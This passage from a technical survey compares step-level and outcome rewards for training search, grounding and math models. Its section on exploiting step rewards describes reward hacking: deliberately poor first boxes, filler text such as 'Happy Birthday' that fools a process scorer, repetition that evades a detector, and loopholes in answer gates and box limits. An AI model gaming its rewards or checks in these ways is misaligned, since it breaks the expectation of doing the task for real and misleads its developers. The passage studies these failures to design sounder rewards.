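Here $v_i$ is the correctness of the answer in completion $i$, $n_i$ is the number of steps it took, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, penalizes long completions. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and each candidate step gets two completions. If one search has a completion that reaches a correct answer in three steps and another that reaches a wrong answer, it scores 0.9³ / 2 = 0.36. If both completions of a second search reach correct answers in four steps, that search scores 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and becomes the preferred step.

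This gave 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps from 4,603 questions. The researchers trained the agent on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better step in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They compared this method with outcome-only training that followed the protocol of Search-R1, a search agent from Jin and colleagues (2025). The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on five question-answering datasets.

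| Training | Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0 |
| Imitation of the preferred steps | about 5,000 | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0 |
| Search-R1 (outcome reward) | 90,000 | 32.8 |
| Step preferences | about 5,000 | 34.5 |

With 5,000 training questions each, the model trained on step preferences scores 13 points higher than the outcome-only model. But the outcome-only model did worse with those 5,000 questions than with no training at all, then gained 10.7 points from another 5,000. Search-R1, trained on nine times as many questions as the 10,000-question model, scores only 0.8 points higher than it. This looks more like a failed training run at 5,000 questions than a steady need for more data, so the step-preference model's 2.5-point lead over the 10,000-question model is a better guide to the benefit of step rewards.

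Even that gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, because ReasonRAG learned from fixed pairs of steps that GPT-4o wrote, while the outcome-only models learned from their own attempts. Copying GPT-4o can't be the whole explanation, because imitating the preferred steps helped so little. Running DPO on whole GPT-4o rollouts ranked by their final answers could separate the remaining causes. ReasonRAG's step scores also come entirely from final answers, so they reward steps that tend to lead to a correct answer, whether or not the evidence supports it.

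### StepSearch: similarity to the right documents

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, check the retrieved documents against the ones that contain the answer. Their agent trained on about 19,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that combine several facts, each with $n$ reference documents. The reward for search $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i^t - m_i,\, 0) \;-\; \frac{\text{documents found before}}{\text{documents retrieved}}$$

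where $c_i^t$ is the similarity between reference document $i$ and the closest document in this search, and $m_i$ is the best similarity from earlier searches. The measure of similarity counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

Suppose earlier searches scored 0.6 for one reference document and 0.1 for another, and the next search scores 0.5 and 0.7. Only the second score improves, so the gain is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3. One of the three documents the search returns is a repeat, so the penalty is 0.33 and the reward is −0.03. The agent gets a negative reward for the search that found the missing document, only because that search also returned a repeat.

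Wang and colleagues add another reward at the end of the rollout for queries that match reference keywords. They compared the full method with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO using only the word overlap between the answer and the reference as the reward. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over four datasets.

| Reward and algorithm | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
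|---|---|---|
| Answer only, GRPO | 21.3 | 30.5 |
| Answer only, PPO | 17.9 | 32.2 |
| Answer, keywords and steps, PPO | 29.4 | 36.2 |

In further runs, the step reward seemed to matter more than the keyword reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell to 32.4% without the step reward but only to 35.7% without the keyword reward. Which part of the step reward helps is less clear. The smaller model reached 29.8% with the similarity gain alone. For the larger model, removing only the repetition penalty gave 31.5%, worse than removing the whole step reward. Either the two sizes need different rewards, or differences of a few points between runs are partly chance.

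Another run with the smaller model suggests that the extra information from scoring intermediate answers may matter more than which steps receive the reward. Wang and colleagues had the model answer the intermediate questions and added its score on them to the final reward. The model reached 28.0%, close to the full method, even though the reward came only at the end.

### SLATE: several versions of the next step

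Samarinas, Chang and Zamani (2026), in *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, change the comparison group as well as the reward. Their system, SLATE, generates five versions of the next step from the same starting point. A 27-billion-parameter judge model scores the reasoning and the search query in each version separately as −1, 0 or 1, and SLATE compares the five totals the way GRPO compares rollouts. If the totals are 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.12, +1.12, 0, −1.12 and −1.12. SLATE then picks one version at random, favoring those with higher scores, runs its search and repeats the procedure.

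Because all five versions share the same history, luck in earlier steps can't affect the comparison. Samarinas and colleagues prove that this can reduce the variance of the advantages by a factor equal to the number of steps, if the steps' rewards are independent and vary by similar amounts. However, a step gets no credit for what happens later. The judge also rates a query before seeing its results, so a well-written query that finds nothing useful still gets the full score.

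SLATE was trained on the same two datasets as Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its average exact match over seven datasets was 46.1%, compared with 43.1% for Search-R1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 39.6%, compared with 30.3%. Not all of the difference comes from step rewards, because SLATE also gives partial credit for answers and a small bonus for finishing early, and Samarinas and colleagues found that the shared starting point adds to the gain from step rewards.

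In each of these comparisons, the researchers who designed the step reward also ran the test. Independent tests may be less favorable. When Zhao and colleagues reimplemented IGPO, an outcome-only reward beat it in four of five set-ups.

### Checking citations in the finished answer

An outcome reward can also give credit for evidence if it checks the citations in the final answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Ground-GRPO. The model receives a question and a set of documents and writes statements with citations. A statement scores 0.5 if it contains a correct answer. It then gains another 0.5 if a language-inference model finds that the cited documents support it, or loses 0.5 if they don't, so a correct statement with a bad citation scores zero.

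Training starts with 300 answerable questions and continues with 3,000 more. Half of the 3,000 can't be answered from the documents, and the model earns a reward for declining to answer those. The main measure is the average of three scores, for correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations. It rose by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and by 7.0 for models that don't. In the reasoning models, the citation score rose by 11.3 points. Qwen3-8B's citation score, for example, rose from 74.7 to 88.0 on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions.

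Ground-GRPO didn't always help. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, training lowered its score for correct answers on ASQA from 62.5 to 51.3 and its overall score from 58.2 to 55.5. As in LAT, the evaluation also measures much the same qualities that training rewards. But language-inference checks on support measure evidence better than resemblance does, and Ground-GRPO gets its gains without scoring the reasoning. Sim and colleagues didn't compare it with a step reward, so their results show that outcome checks can improve citations, but not that they are the best way.

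In some tasks, the final result is itself an attribution, so an outcome reward is already an attribution reward. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a passage cites. The model can use any search strategy within a limit of five actions, and it receives a reward of 1 if its final choice is correct and 0 otherwise. Step rewards could only help it find the source more efficiently.

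### Step rewards for math problems

In mathematics, researchers can often check steps against a known solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for long answers. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test problems and, for some versions, the share of valid reasoning on a sample of 45.

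| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 56 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 |
| 90% outcome, 10% process | 49.3 | |
| 50% outcome, 50% process | 57.4 | |
| 10% outcome, 90% process | 61.1 | 60 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |

The process reward led to the most accurate answers but the least valid reasoning. In their abstract, Palandye and colleagues say it produces more valid steps, but their figures show the opposite. The model trained on the process reward alone wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Its accuracy is not as surprising as it seems, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer, so the model also earns process reward for a correct answer. Adding a small outcome reward may restore valid reasoning, but the evidence is only suggestive because each figure comes from one training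 run and there were only 45 problems.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided most scorer errors by generating their own problems. Each problem comes from a graph of quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, so a program can compare every step of a solution with the correct calculation. They trained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations.

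They tried a mixture of the two rewards and a strict reward, which gives credit for a correct answer only if every step is correct. A solution with a correct answer and 11 of 12 steps right gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 11/12 = 0.93 from a mixture with 80% process reward, and 0 from the strict reward. LAT's gate works in the other direction, so a correct answer with bad evidence still gets some reward.

On problems with 15 to 20 operations, adding process checks raised the single-attempt success rate by 4% to 5%, and the strict reward helped further. The model could probably learn from the strict reward because the training problems were only slightly harder than those it had already learned, so some attempts were entirely correct and earned the reward. The test counts a solution as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, so part of the gain may come from better reasoning behind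 answers that were already right.

These results support step rewards when a program can check each step exactly. A retriever or a judge model checks steps less reliably, and under a strict reward, a perfect rollout would lose its whole reward if one step were wrongly rejected.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Many comparisons of rewards give each method the same number of questions or updates, even though some rewards need far more computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested how much this matters with 1,668 training runs on six small models. Their main step reward resembles ReasonRAG's. They cut each solution at five points, generate four continuations from each cut and count how many reach the correct answer. If one of the four continuations starting before a segment succeeds, and three of the four starting after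 it succeed, the segment gets +0.5 credit.

The continuations made up 91% of the text generated in training. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, but only 50 with the step reward. The table shows how far the step reward was ahead or behind on competition math problems, in percentage points.

| What both methods had equally | Step reward minus outcome reward |
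|---|---|
| Updates | +1.5 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |
| Training time | −7.8 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because generating text in large batches takes less time than training on it. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the step reward was 6.8 points behind the outcome reward at equal tokens and 2.2 points behind at equal training time. None of the study's four kinds of step reward beat the outcome reward at equal training time. The results were consistent across repeated runs, which few other studies of these rewards report.

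This is strong evidence against estimating step rewards by sampling many continuations, at least for small models and math problems. It is weaker evidence against attribution rewards, which vary widely in how much compute they need. IGPO's scoring adds almost no training time, and LAT's retriever only has to compare crops with sentences. SLATE needs more compute because a large judge model has to rate 20 candidates for a question with four steps. ReasonRAG used less training time than Search-R1 on the researchers' own four GPUs, but that figure can't include the compute GPT-4o used to build the training data.

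An outcome-only baseline may also be weak for reasons unrelated to credit assignment. In the same experiments, Singh and colleagues improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points, using the same number of tokens, by training on problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of that result. If such a simple change can add a point or more, the smaller gains from step rewards are reliable only if they hold up against a well-tuned baseline in repeated runs.

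### Accuracy, evidence, data and transfer

Step rewards probably make search agents' answers more accurate, and they seem to help small models most. StepSearch and SLATE gained roughly 8 to 9 points over the better outcome-only baseline with 3-billion-parameter models, but 3 to 4 points with 7-billion-parameter models. EG-GRPO's average gain also shrank with model size. Small models produce fewer correct rollouts to learn from, so the advantage may keep shrinking as models improve. The most useful step rewards add information that the final answer lacks, such as which documents contain the facts. Rewards that only redistribute information from final answers have a weaker record in comparisons that use equal computation.

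The claim that step rewards improve evidence quality has the least support, although better evidence is the main reason to use attribution rewards. The main tests of ReasonRAG, StepSearch and SLATE measure answers, so they don't show whether the evidence improved. LAT measures evidence, and its step reward adds about 3 points of box accuracy over outcome rewards alone. A better test would train one model with checks on each step and another with checks on the final citations, then have people or an unrelated judge assess whether the evidence supports each claim.

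Step rewards can reduce the number of training questions, but the benefit is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. StepSearch used 19,000 questions and Search-R1 used 170,000, but the questions came from different datasets, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their method would perform with as much data. Each StepSearch question also comes with reference documents and keywords for every intermediate step. Using fewer questions does reduce the work when these labels already exist, but otherwise the developer has to do more work on each question.

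The gains seem to transfer to new datasets. StepSearch's 7-billion-parameter model beat answer-only PPO by 1.8 points on MuSiQue, its training dataset, and by an average of 4.8 points on the three others. Most of that average came from a 10.3-point gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA; the gain on HotpotQA was only 0.6. ReasonRAG beat the outcome-only model trained on 10,000 questions by 5.3 points on Bamboogle and 0.2 on MuSiQue, neither of which ReasonRAG had trained on. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so 5.3 points is about seven answers. These datasets all ask for short facts from Wikipedia, so they don't show whether a step reward learned on them would help with contracts or scanned accounts.

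## How do models exploit step rewards, and what makes training unstable?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Liu and colleagues produced a clear example when they trained LAT on its step and format rewards alone. They removed the rewards for the answer and the final box, then removed the outcome gate, so the model could earn the full step reward with a wrong answer. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of correct answers and the second is the step score.

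| Test | Supervised stage only | All rewards | Step reward with gate | Step reward without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one page | 67.1 / 32.8 | 73.6 / 64.6 | 72.7 / 59.8 | 67.0 / 56.0 |
| Papers, one page | 44.7 / 13.0 | 45.4 / 35.5 | 44.9 / 44.2 | 45.0 / 60.7 |
| Wikipedia, three pages | 59.4 / 44.0 | 64.5 / 71.8 | 59.0 / 67.1 | 31.7 / 81.7 |
| Papers, three pages | 46.5 / 28.2 | 51.2 / 46.3 | 50.7 / 54.7 | 37.6 / 63.2 |

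On questions about three Wikipedia pages, the step score rose from 71.8 with all rewards to 81.7, while correct answers fell from 64.5% to 31.7%. The model had reached 59.4% after the supervised stage, so the training damaged skills it already had. Keeping the gate prevented most of this loss.

The answers collapsed only on questions with three pages, probably because a model can match a sentence to a region of a distractor page as easily as to a region of the right one. The model may also have stopped replying "No answer" when the right page was missing, but that would lower the score by 9 points at most, since LAT with all rewards got only 267 such questions right out of 3,000 questions in the test.

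On single pages, the boxes became less accurate. For papers, the step score more than quadrupled from its level after the supervised stage, but the share of correct final boxes fell from 27.0% to 22.6%.

### Repeated boxes

Liu and colleagues report that without LAT's limit of 0.5 on the IoU between any two boxes, the model tended to reuse large, redundant regions from step to step. Search agents can similarly repeat themselves, so STAMP and EG-GRPO give credit only for the first discovery.

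The limit stops exact repetition, but a model could easily get around it. If a model moves a 300-unit-wide box 100 units to the right, the old and new boxes share 200 units of a combined 400, giving an IoU of exactly 0.5, which the limit allows. A chain with only one cited region avoids the limit because it has no pair of boxes to compare. The formula therefore favors short chains over the gradual narrowing that LAT is meant to teach. Both loopholes follow from the formula, and Liu and colleagues don't report either in practice. A lenient similarity cut-off can also let oversized boxes through.

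### Poor answers that pass the gate

The gate requires an accuracy reward of at least 0.4, so it can be no stricter than that reward. A soft exact match, where either the model's answer or the reference answer contains the other, adds 0.5, so the model's answer passes whatever its recall. Without a soft exact match, the answer needs a recall of at least 0.8. The table applies these rules to the reference answer "24,000 cases in Latin America".

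| Answer | Soft match | Recall | Accuracy reward | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 18,000 or 24,000 cases in Latin America | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 18,000 cases in Latin America | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | yes |
| about 24,000 | no | 0.2 | 0.1 | no |

The single digit passes because it is a substring of the reference. An empty answer would also pass unless the code excludes it, because the empty string is a substring of every string. The answer with two figures passes because it contains the reference. It also gets the full accuracy reward, so a model that is uncertain between two figures isn't penalized for giving both. The wrong figure passes because recall counts every word equally and the figure is only one word in five. A longer answer could pass with the word "not" missing. The answer "about 24,000" is right but fails.

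Fragments earn less accuracy reward than complete answers, so training should favor the complete answer when the model knows it. But this incentive may not exist, because the paper's appendix treats every match as having full recall and a reward of 1, which would give the single digit the same reward as the complete answer. The 20-character limit from *VISA*'s evaluation would reject the digit, but it would also reject the correct "24,000" and accept the answer with two figures.

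This analysis is based on the formula, and no one has observed the failure in LAT. But Liu and colleagues also measure accuracy with the soft match, so a model that learned to give lists or fragments would appear to have improved.

### Deliberately poor first boxes

Rewarding improvement can train a model to start badly, because the same final answer earns a larger reward when the first answer is worse. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a first box, criticizes it and then draws a final box. To encourage useful corrections, the researchers rewarded the rise in IoU from the first box to the final one. With the simplest version of this reward, the first boxes improved for a while, and then their IoU collapsed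 toward zero.

One might expect a separate reward for the first box to prevent this, but the terms cancel. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the IoU rewards for the first and final boxes. If the final box is better, the model gets an improvement reward of $u_2 - u_1$. If it is worse, the model gets a penalty of the same form. In both cases the total is

$$u_1 + u_2 + (u_2 - u_1) = 2u_2$$

The total doesn't depend on the first box, so nothing in these terms keeps it accurate.

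Mehrab and colleagues stopped this collapse by adding a baseline to the improvement reward. Before training, they ran SAM3, a separate segmentation model, on every training question and recorded its IoU. The improvement reward now counts only how far the final box outscores both the first box and SAM3's box. It equals $\max(0, u_2 - \max(u_1, b))$, where $b$ is SAM3's score on the same scale. As long as the first box scores below both SAM3's box and the final box, improving the first box now raises the total reward.

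With this fix, the model can get almost no reward for correcting its own box when SAM3's is nearly perfect. The original incentive also returns when SAM3 finds nothing, because SAM3's score is then zero.

Another reward requires the box for a part to lie inside the box for the whole object. A model could satisfy this by copying the object's box, so the part's box must also be strictly smaller. A box one pixel smaller would still pass, so the IoU and tightness rewards have to penalize it.

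Bad first boxes can also come from the training examples. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026), a model sees its own box drawn on the image and corrects it. The first set of supervised examples began with randomly distorted copies of the correct boxes. The model learned to imitate these bad starts, which then biased the reward estimates during reinforcement learning. Using examples that began with the model's own mistakes solved the problem.

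### An unstable six-part reward

Tripathy and Krishnan also had trouble with a complicated reward. In early experiments, it had six parts (improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation) and 15 adjustable parameters. GRPO training was unstable because the variance of the rewards stayed high and the parts partly cancelled each other. For example, the efficiency reward could encourage the model to stop early when the improvement reward encourages another correction.

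They replaced all this with the IoU of the final box plus 0.1 times the share of boxes in a valid format, and training became stable. Mehrab and colleagues' system trained successfully with a reward of about ten parts, so the number of parts can't fully explain the instability. Most of those ten parts measure how close a box or a point is to the reference, so they rarely conflict.

The simple reward made training stable, but it didn't make the corrections useful. After GRPO, the model's first box was correct for 79.4% of test images and its last box for 73.9%. The untrained model got 79.6% with a single box. After the supervised stage, the last box had been correct for only 64.0% of images, so GRPO only reduced the harm from repeated correction.

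### Thinking without solving

Adding up step rewards can cause a more severe failure. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' math labels and used it to train three models. The usual method gives each step the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In one of their rollouts, the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The third column shows the usual sum, and the last shows their alternative, PURE.

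| Step | Reward | Sum from this step on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When step rewards are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely, including the good ones, so the model learns to plan and never solve the problem. PURE instead gives every step up to the worst one the reward of the worst step, and gives later steps zero. The table shows the exact rule, but Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation in training. Under this rule, a good plan gets no reward if the solution fails, and the model can't get more reward by adding steps.

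When step rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With PURE, training was stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%, close to the 48.3% from checking final answers alone. Training with the process reward also matched the accuracy of the answer check on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many steps.

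PURE delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At step 270, the process reward jumped while correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores couldn't reflect whether a solution followed. This happened in every run that used process rewards alone.

A different exploit came from how the researchers first calculated advantages. They subtracted an average reward once for every step, which penalized solutions with many steps, so the model wrote its whole solution as one very long step. Subtracting the average per token instead removed that incentive.

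Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average score on five benchmarks to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from AMC23, a 40-question test where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by 0.6 points. With the two other base models, adding the answer checks raised the five-benchmark average by 2 and 3 points.

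Answer checks can also fail. In another run, which used both kinds of reward but doubled the process reward, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model found forms of repetition that their detector missed.

PURE's main drawback is that it doesn't credit good steps before the worst one. In the table, the planning steps get the same −0.70 as the mistake in step 7. LAT also scores a rollout by its weakest step, but it spreads the result over the steps after the mistake as well.

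### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

One way to prevent hacking is to add only rewards that can't change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a method called potential-based shaping has this property. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, which for a language model is the question and the text so far. The reward for moving from one state to the next is the change in potential:

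$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, as in EG-GRPO. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is set to zero at the end of every rollout, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends on the question alone, so it changes the total reward of every rollout on that question by the same amount and leaves their ranking as it was.

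For example, the potential could be the share of the necessary facts that a search agent has found. With no discount, a search that finds a third of them gets 0.33 immediately, and the agent loses all the shaping reward it has collected when it finishes. Losing a fact and finding it again would earn no net reward. In ordinary GRPO, shaping would have no effect, because each rollout gets a single total reward and shaping adds the same constant to every total in the group, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Shaping can help only if the algorithm credits each step separately.

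LAT's step reward doesn't meet the condition. Two rollouts with the same correct answer can differ by up to 1 point because of their boxes, and LAT never subtracts that difference later. Suppose one policy answers 90% of questions correctly with distinct boxes that don't match its steps, and another answers 80% correctly with boxes that do. If the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first policy averages 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 from the accuracy and step rewards, and the second averages 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so training would favor the less accurate policy.

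This may be what a developer wants. If two policies give equally good answers, shaping leaves them tied even if one cites better evidence. A reward meant to make models cite better evidence therefore has to break the condition, unless the outcome reward already checks the citations. In that case, shaping could help the model learn to find good citations faster.

### Conditional reward modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use shaping to design a reward model for math problems. Their method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), estimates the probability $h(t)$ that step $t$ is the first to go irreparably wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution of $T$ steps is correct is then

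$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h(t))$$

With $\log S$ as the potential, the reward for each step is $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$. If three steps have $h$ values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, their rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69. The total is $\log 0.405$, or about −0.90.

CRM's rewards are never above zero, so a model gains nothing by repeating itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained with two other process reward models, the policy wrote increasingly long and repetitive text, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With CRM, repetition stayed low and accuracy kept improving.

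They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model and tested it on six benchmarks. These are the average scores.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | 36.9 |
| PURE, without answer checks | 42.2 |
| Answer checks only | 43.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 |
| CRM with answer checks | 49.7 |

CRM's biggest lead is on AIME24, which has only 30 questions, but it stays ahead of PURE and the answer checks without that test.

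The step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, which differs between rollouts, so they are equivalent to a single outcome reward based on the model's estimated probability that the solution is correct. The shaping theorem guarantees only that the step rewards don't distort this estimate, which may itself be wrong. A very short response could also avoid most of the penalties if CRM didn't recognize it as a failure.

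CRM also needs training solutions with the first wrong step labeled. On one benchmark, it picked a correct solution from 128 candidates for 38.2% of problems without those labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. To use CRM for grounded reasoning, developers would need examples that mark the first step that goes wrong because of its evidence.

### Process scores only when every rollout fails

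LAT's gate gives no step reward to a rollout with a wrong answer, even if the model found the right table and then misread one figure. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) applies a gate to the whole group of rollouts instead. If some rollouts are right and others wrong, it uses ordinary GRPO with the outcome reward. It uses process scores only if all the rollouts are wrong, when the outcome reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Such groups are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got every rollout wrong on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset, and on 82.9% in a harder dataset.

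When the gate opens, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores, then normalizes these sums across all steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with multiplying the scores into one reward for the whole rollout. The table shows the small model's average accuracy, in percent, on six math benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 24.8%.

| Use of process scores | On every problem | Only when all rollouts fail |
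|---|---|---|
| One reward for the rollout | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The gate makes a much larger difference than separate credit for steps. VeriGate's overall gain over GRPO is a modest 3.0 percentage points, and about two thirds of it comes from one benchmark. The 20% gain in the abstract is an average of relative improvements. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

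To test for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues scored solutions with a second reward model not used in training. The model trained on one pooled process reward got 0.51 from the training scorer but 0.03 from the other. VeriGate's model got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This is good evidence that pooling led the policy to exploit the training scorer. But both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the better reasoning scores didn't bring more correct answers.

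VeriGate's sums are also biased toward early steps. Suppose a group's rollouts all have five steps, and every step scores 0.5. From the first step to the last, the sums are 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which give advantages of +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. All the steps are equally good, but training reinforces the early ones and discourages the late ones. This bias resembles the failure Cheng and colleagues found. The gate limits the bias by keeping the process scores out of most other updates.

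For attribution, VeriGate ignores evidence in too many cases. It never compares the citations behind right answers, which LAT's gate allows.

### Fading out the process reward

A process reward can be useful early in training and harmful later. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers, with tasks ranging from choosing shots to "fine cut" work on sound and transitions. A judge model scored every turn, and the researchers added the normalized scores to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. They kept this weight fixed for all 50 updates in one version and reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another. Scores run from 0 to 1.

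| Training | Overall score | Fine cut | Tool calls per rollout | Rollouts cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Fading process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

The judge rewarded good habits such as looking at the footage and checking for errors. When the process reward had a fixed weight, the model overdid these habits. It made three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only model and often ran out of turns or tokens before delivering anything. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Gradually reducing the weight during training removed most of this problem and kept some of the benefit, as the model still looked at more footage and reasoned longer than the outcome-only model.

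Nearly all of the gain over outcome-only training comes from fine cut, the longest task. Good and bad turns are most mixed there, so giving every turn the same credit is least accurate. On the other three tasks, the two methods scored almost the same, averaging 0.568 and 0.559. Zhao and colleagues evaluated each trained model four times, but repeated evaluations don't show how much results vary between training runs. They also chose when to fade the weight after seeing training go wrong with a fixed weight, so another developer might need a trial run to find the right moment.

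Fading works here because the outcome reward measures the finished edit, which is what the user wants. In grounded reasoning, if the outcome reward checked only the answer, no reward would depend on the quality of the evidence once the process weight reached zero. A developer who fades the step reward would therefore need to keep checking the final citations, as Ground-GRPO does.

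## Why does the choice of threshold matter so much?

Liu and colleagues set all three cut-offs in LAT's step reward by hand. They based the answer cut-off of 0.4 on a manual check of word overlap. The cut-off of 0.5 for the overlap between boxes is the conventional value for deciding whether two boxes match.

The researchers chose the similarity cut-off of 0.3 using examples they had corrected by hand for supervised training. They calculated the similarity between each step and its cited region, left out pairs that scored zero, and recorded the highest and lowest values for each type of answer in each dataset. They then picked a value slightly above the lowest, so a few good pairs fall below it. This procedure measures only good pairs, so it can't show how many bad pairs the cut-off would accept. If a sentence paired with the wrong table usually scores 0.4, for example, a cut-off of 0.3 accepts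 most wrong evidence.

Liu and colleagues tried one other threshold, 0.5, on single pages from both datasets. The answers and final boxes were worse than at 0.3, and the step score didn't improve. The step score always uses a threshold of 0.3, so a model that had learned to reach 0.5 would have scored very well on it. They attribute the poor results to too few rollouts reaching 0.5 for the model to learn from. They didn't test 0.2 or 0.4, so they know only that 0.3 beats 0.5. They list the hand-set thresholds as a limitation but say that fixed values make training stable, which they didn't test against an adaptive threshold.

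### When every rollout gets the same result

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so a cut-off only helps if some rollouts pass and others fail. If each of $G$ rollouts passes independently with probability $p$, they all pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) adds these two terms to get the chance of a group with no signal. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

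$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that a rollout passes | Mixed groups of 4 | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a threshold that 95% of rollouts pass produces as few mixed groups as one that 5% pass. *DRIFT* (2026) aims for at least 80% mixed groups. Groups of eight meet that target when the pass rate is between 20% and 80%.

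At the low end of the table, rewards are too sparse. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run with groups of four rollouts and a reward for exactly matching the reference answer. No rollout earned that reward in several hundred training steps, and the model learned only from a small reward for correct formatting. After a switch to partial credit for shared words, the average reward was already 0.23 at step 5. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) describes the same problem with small lesions on medical scans, where every predicted box may fall short of a fixed overlap threshold.

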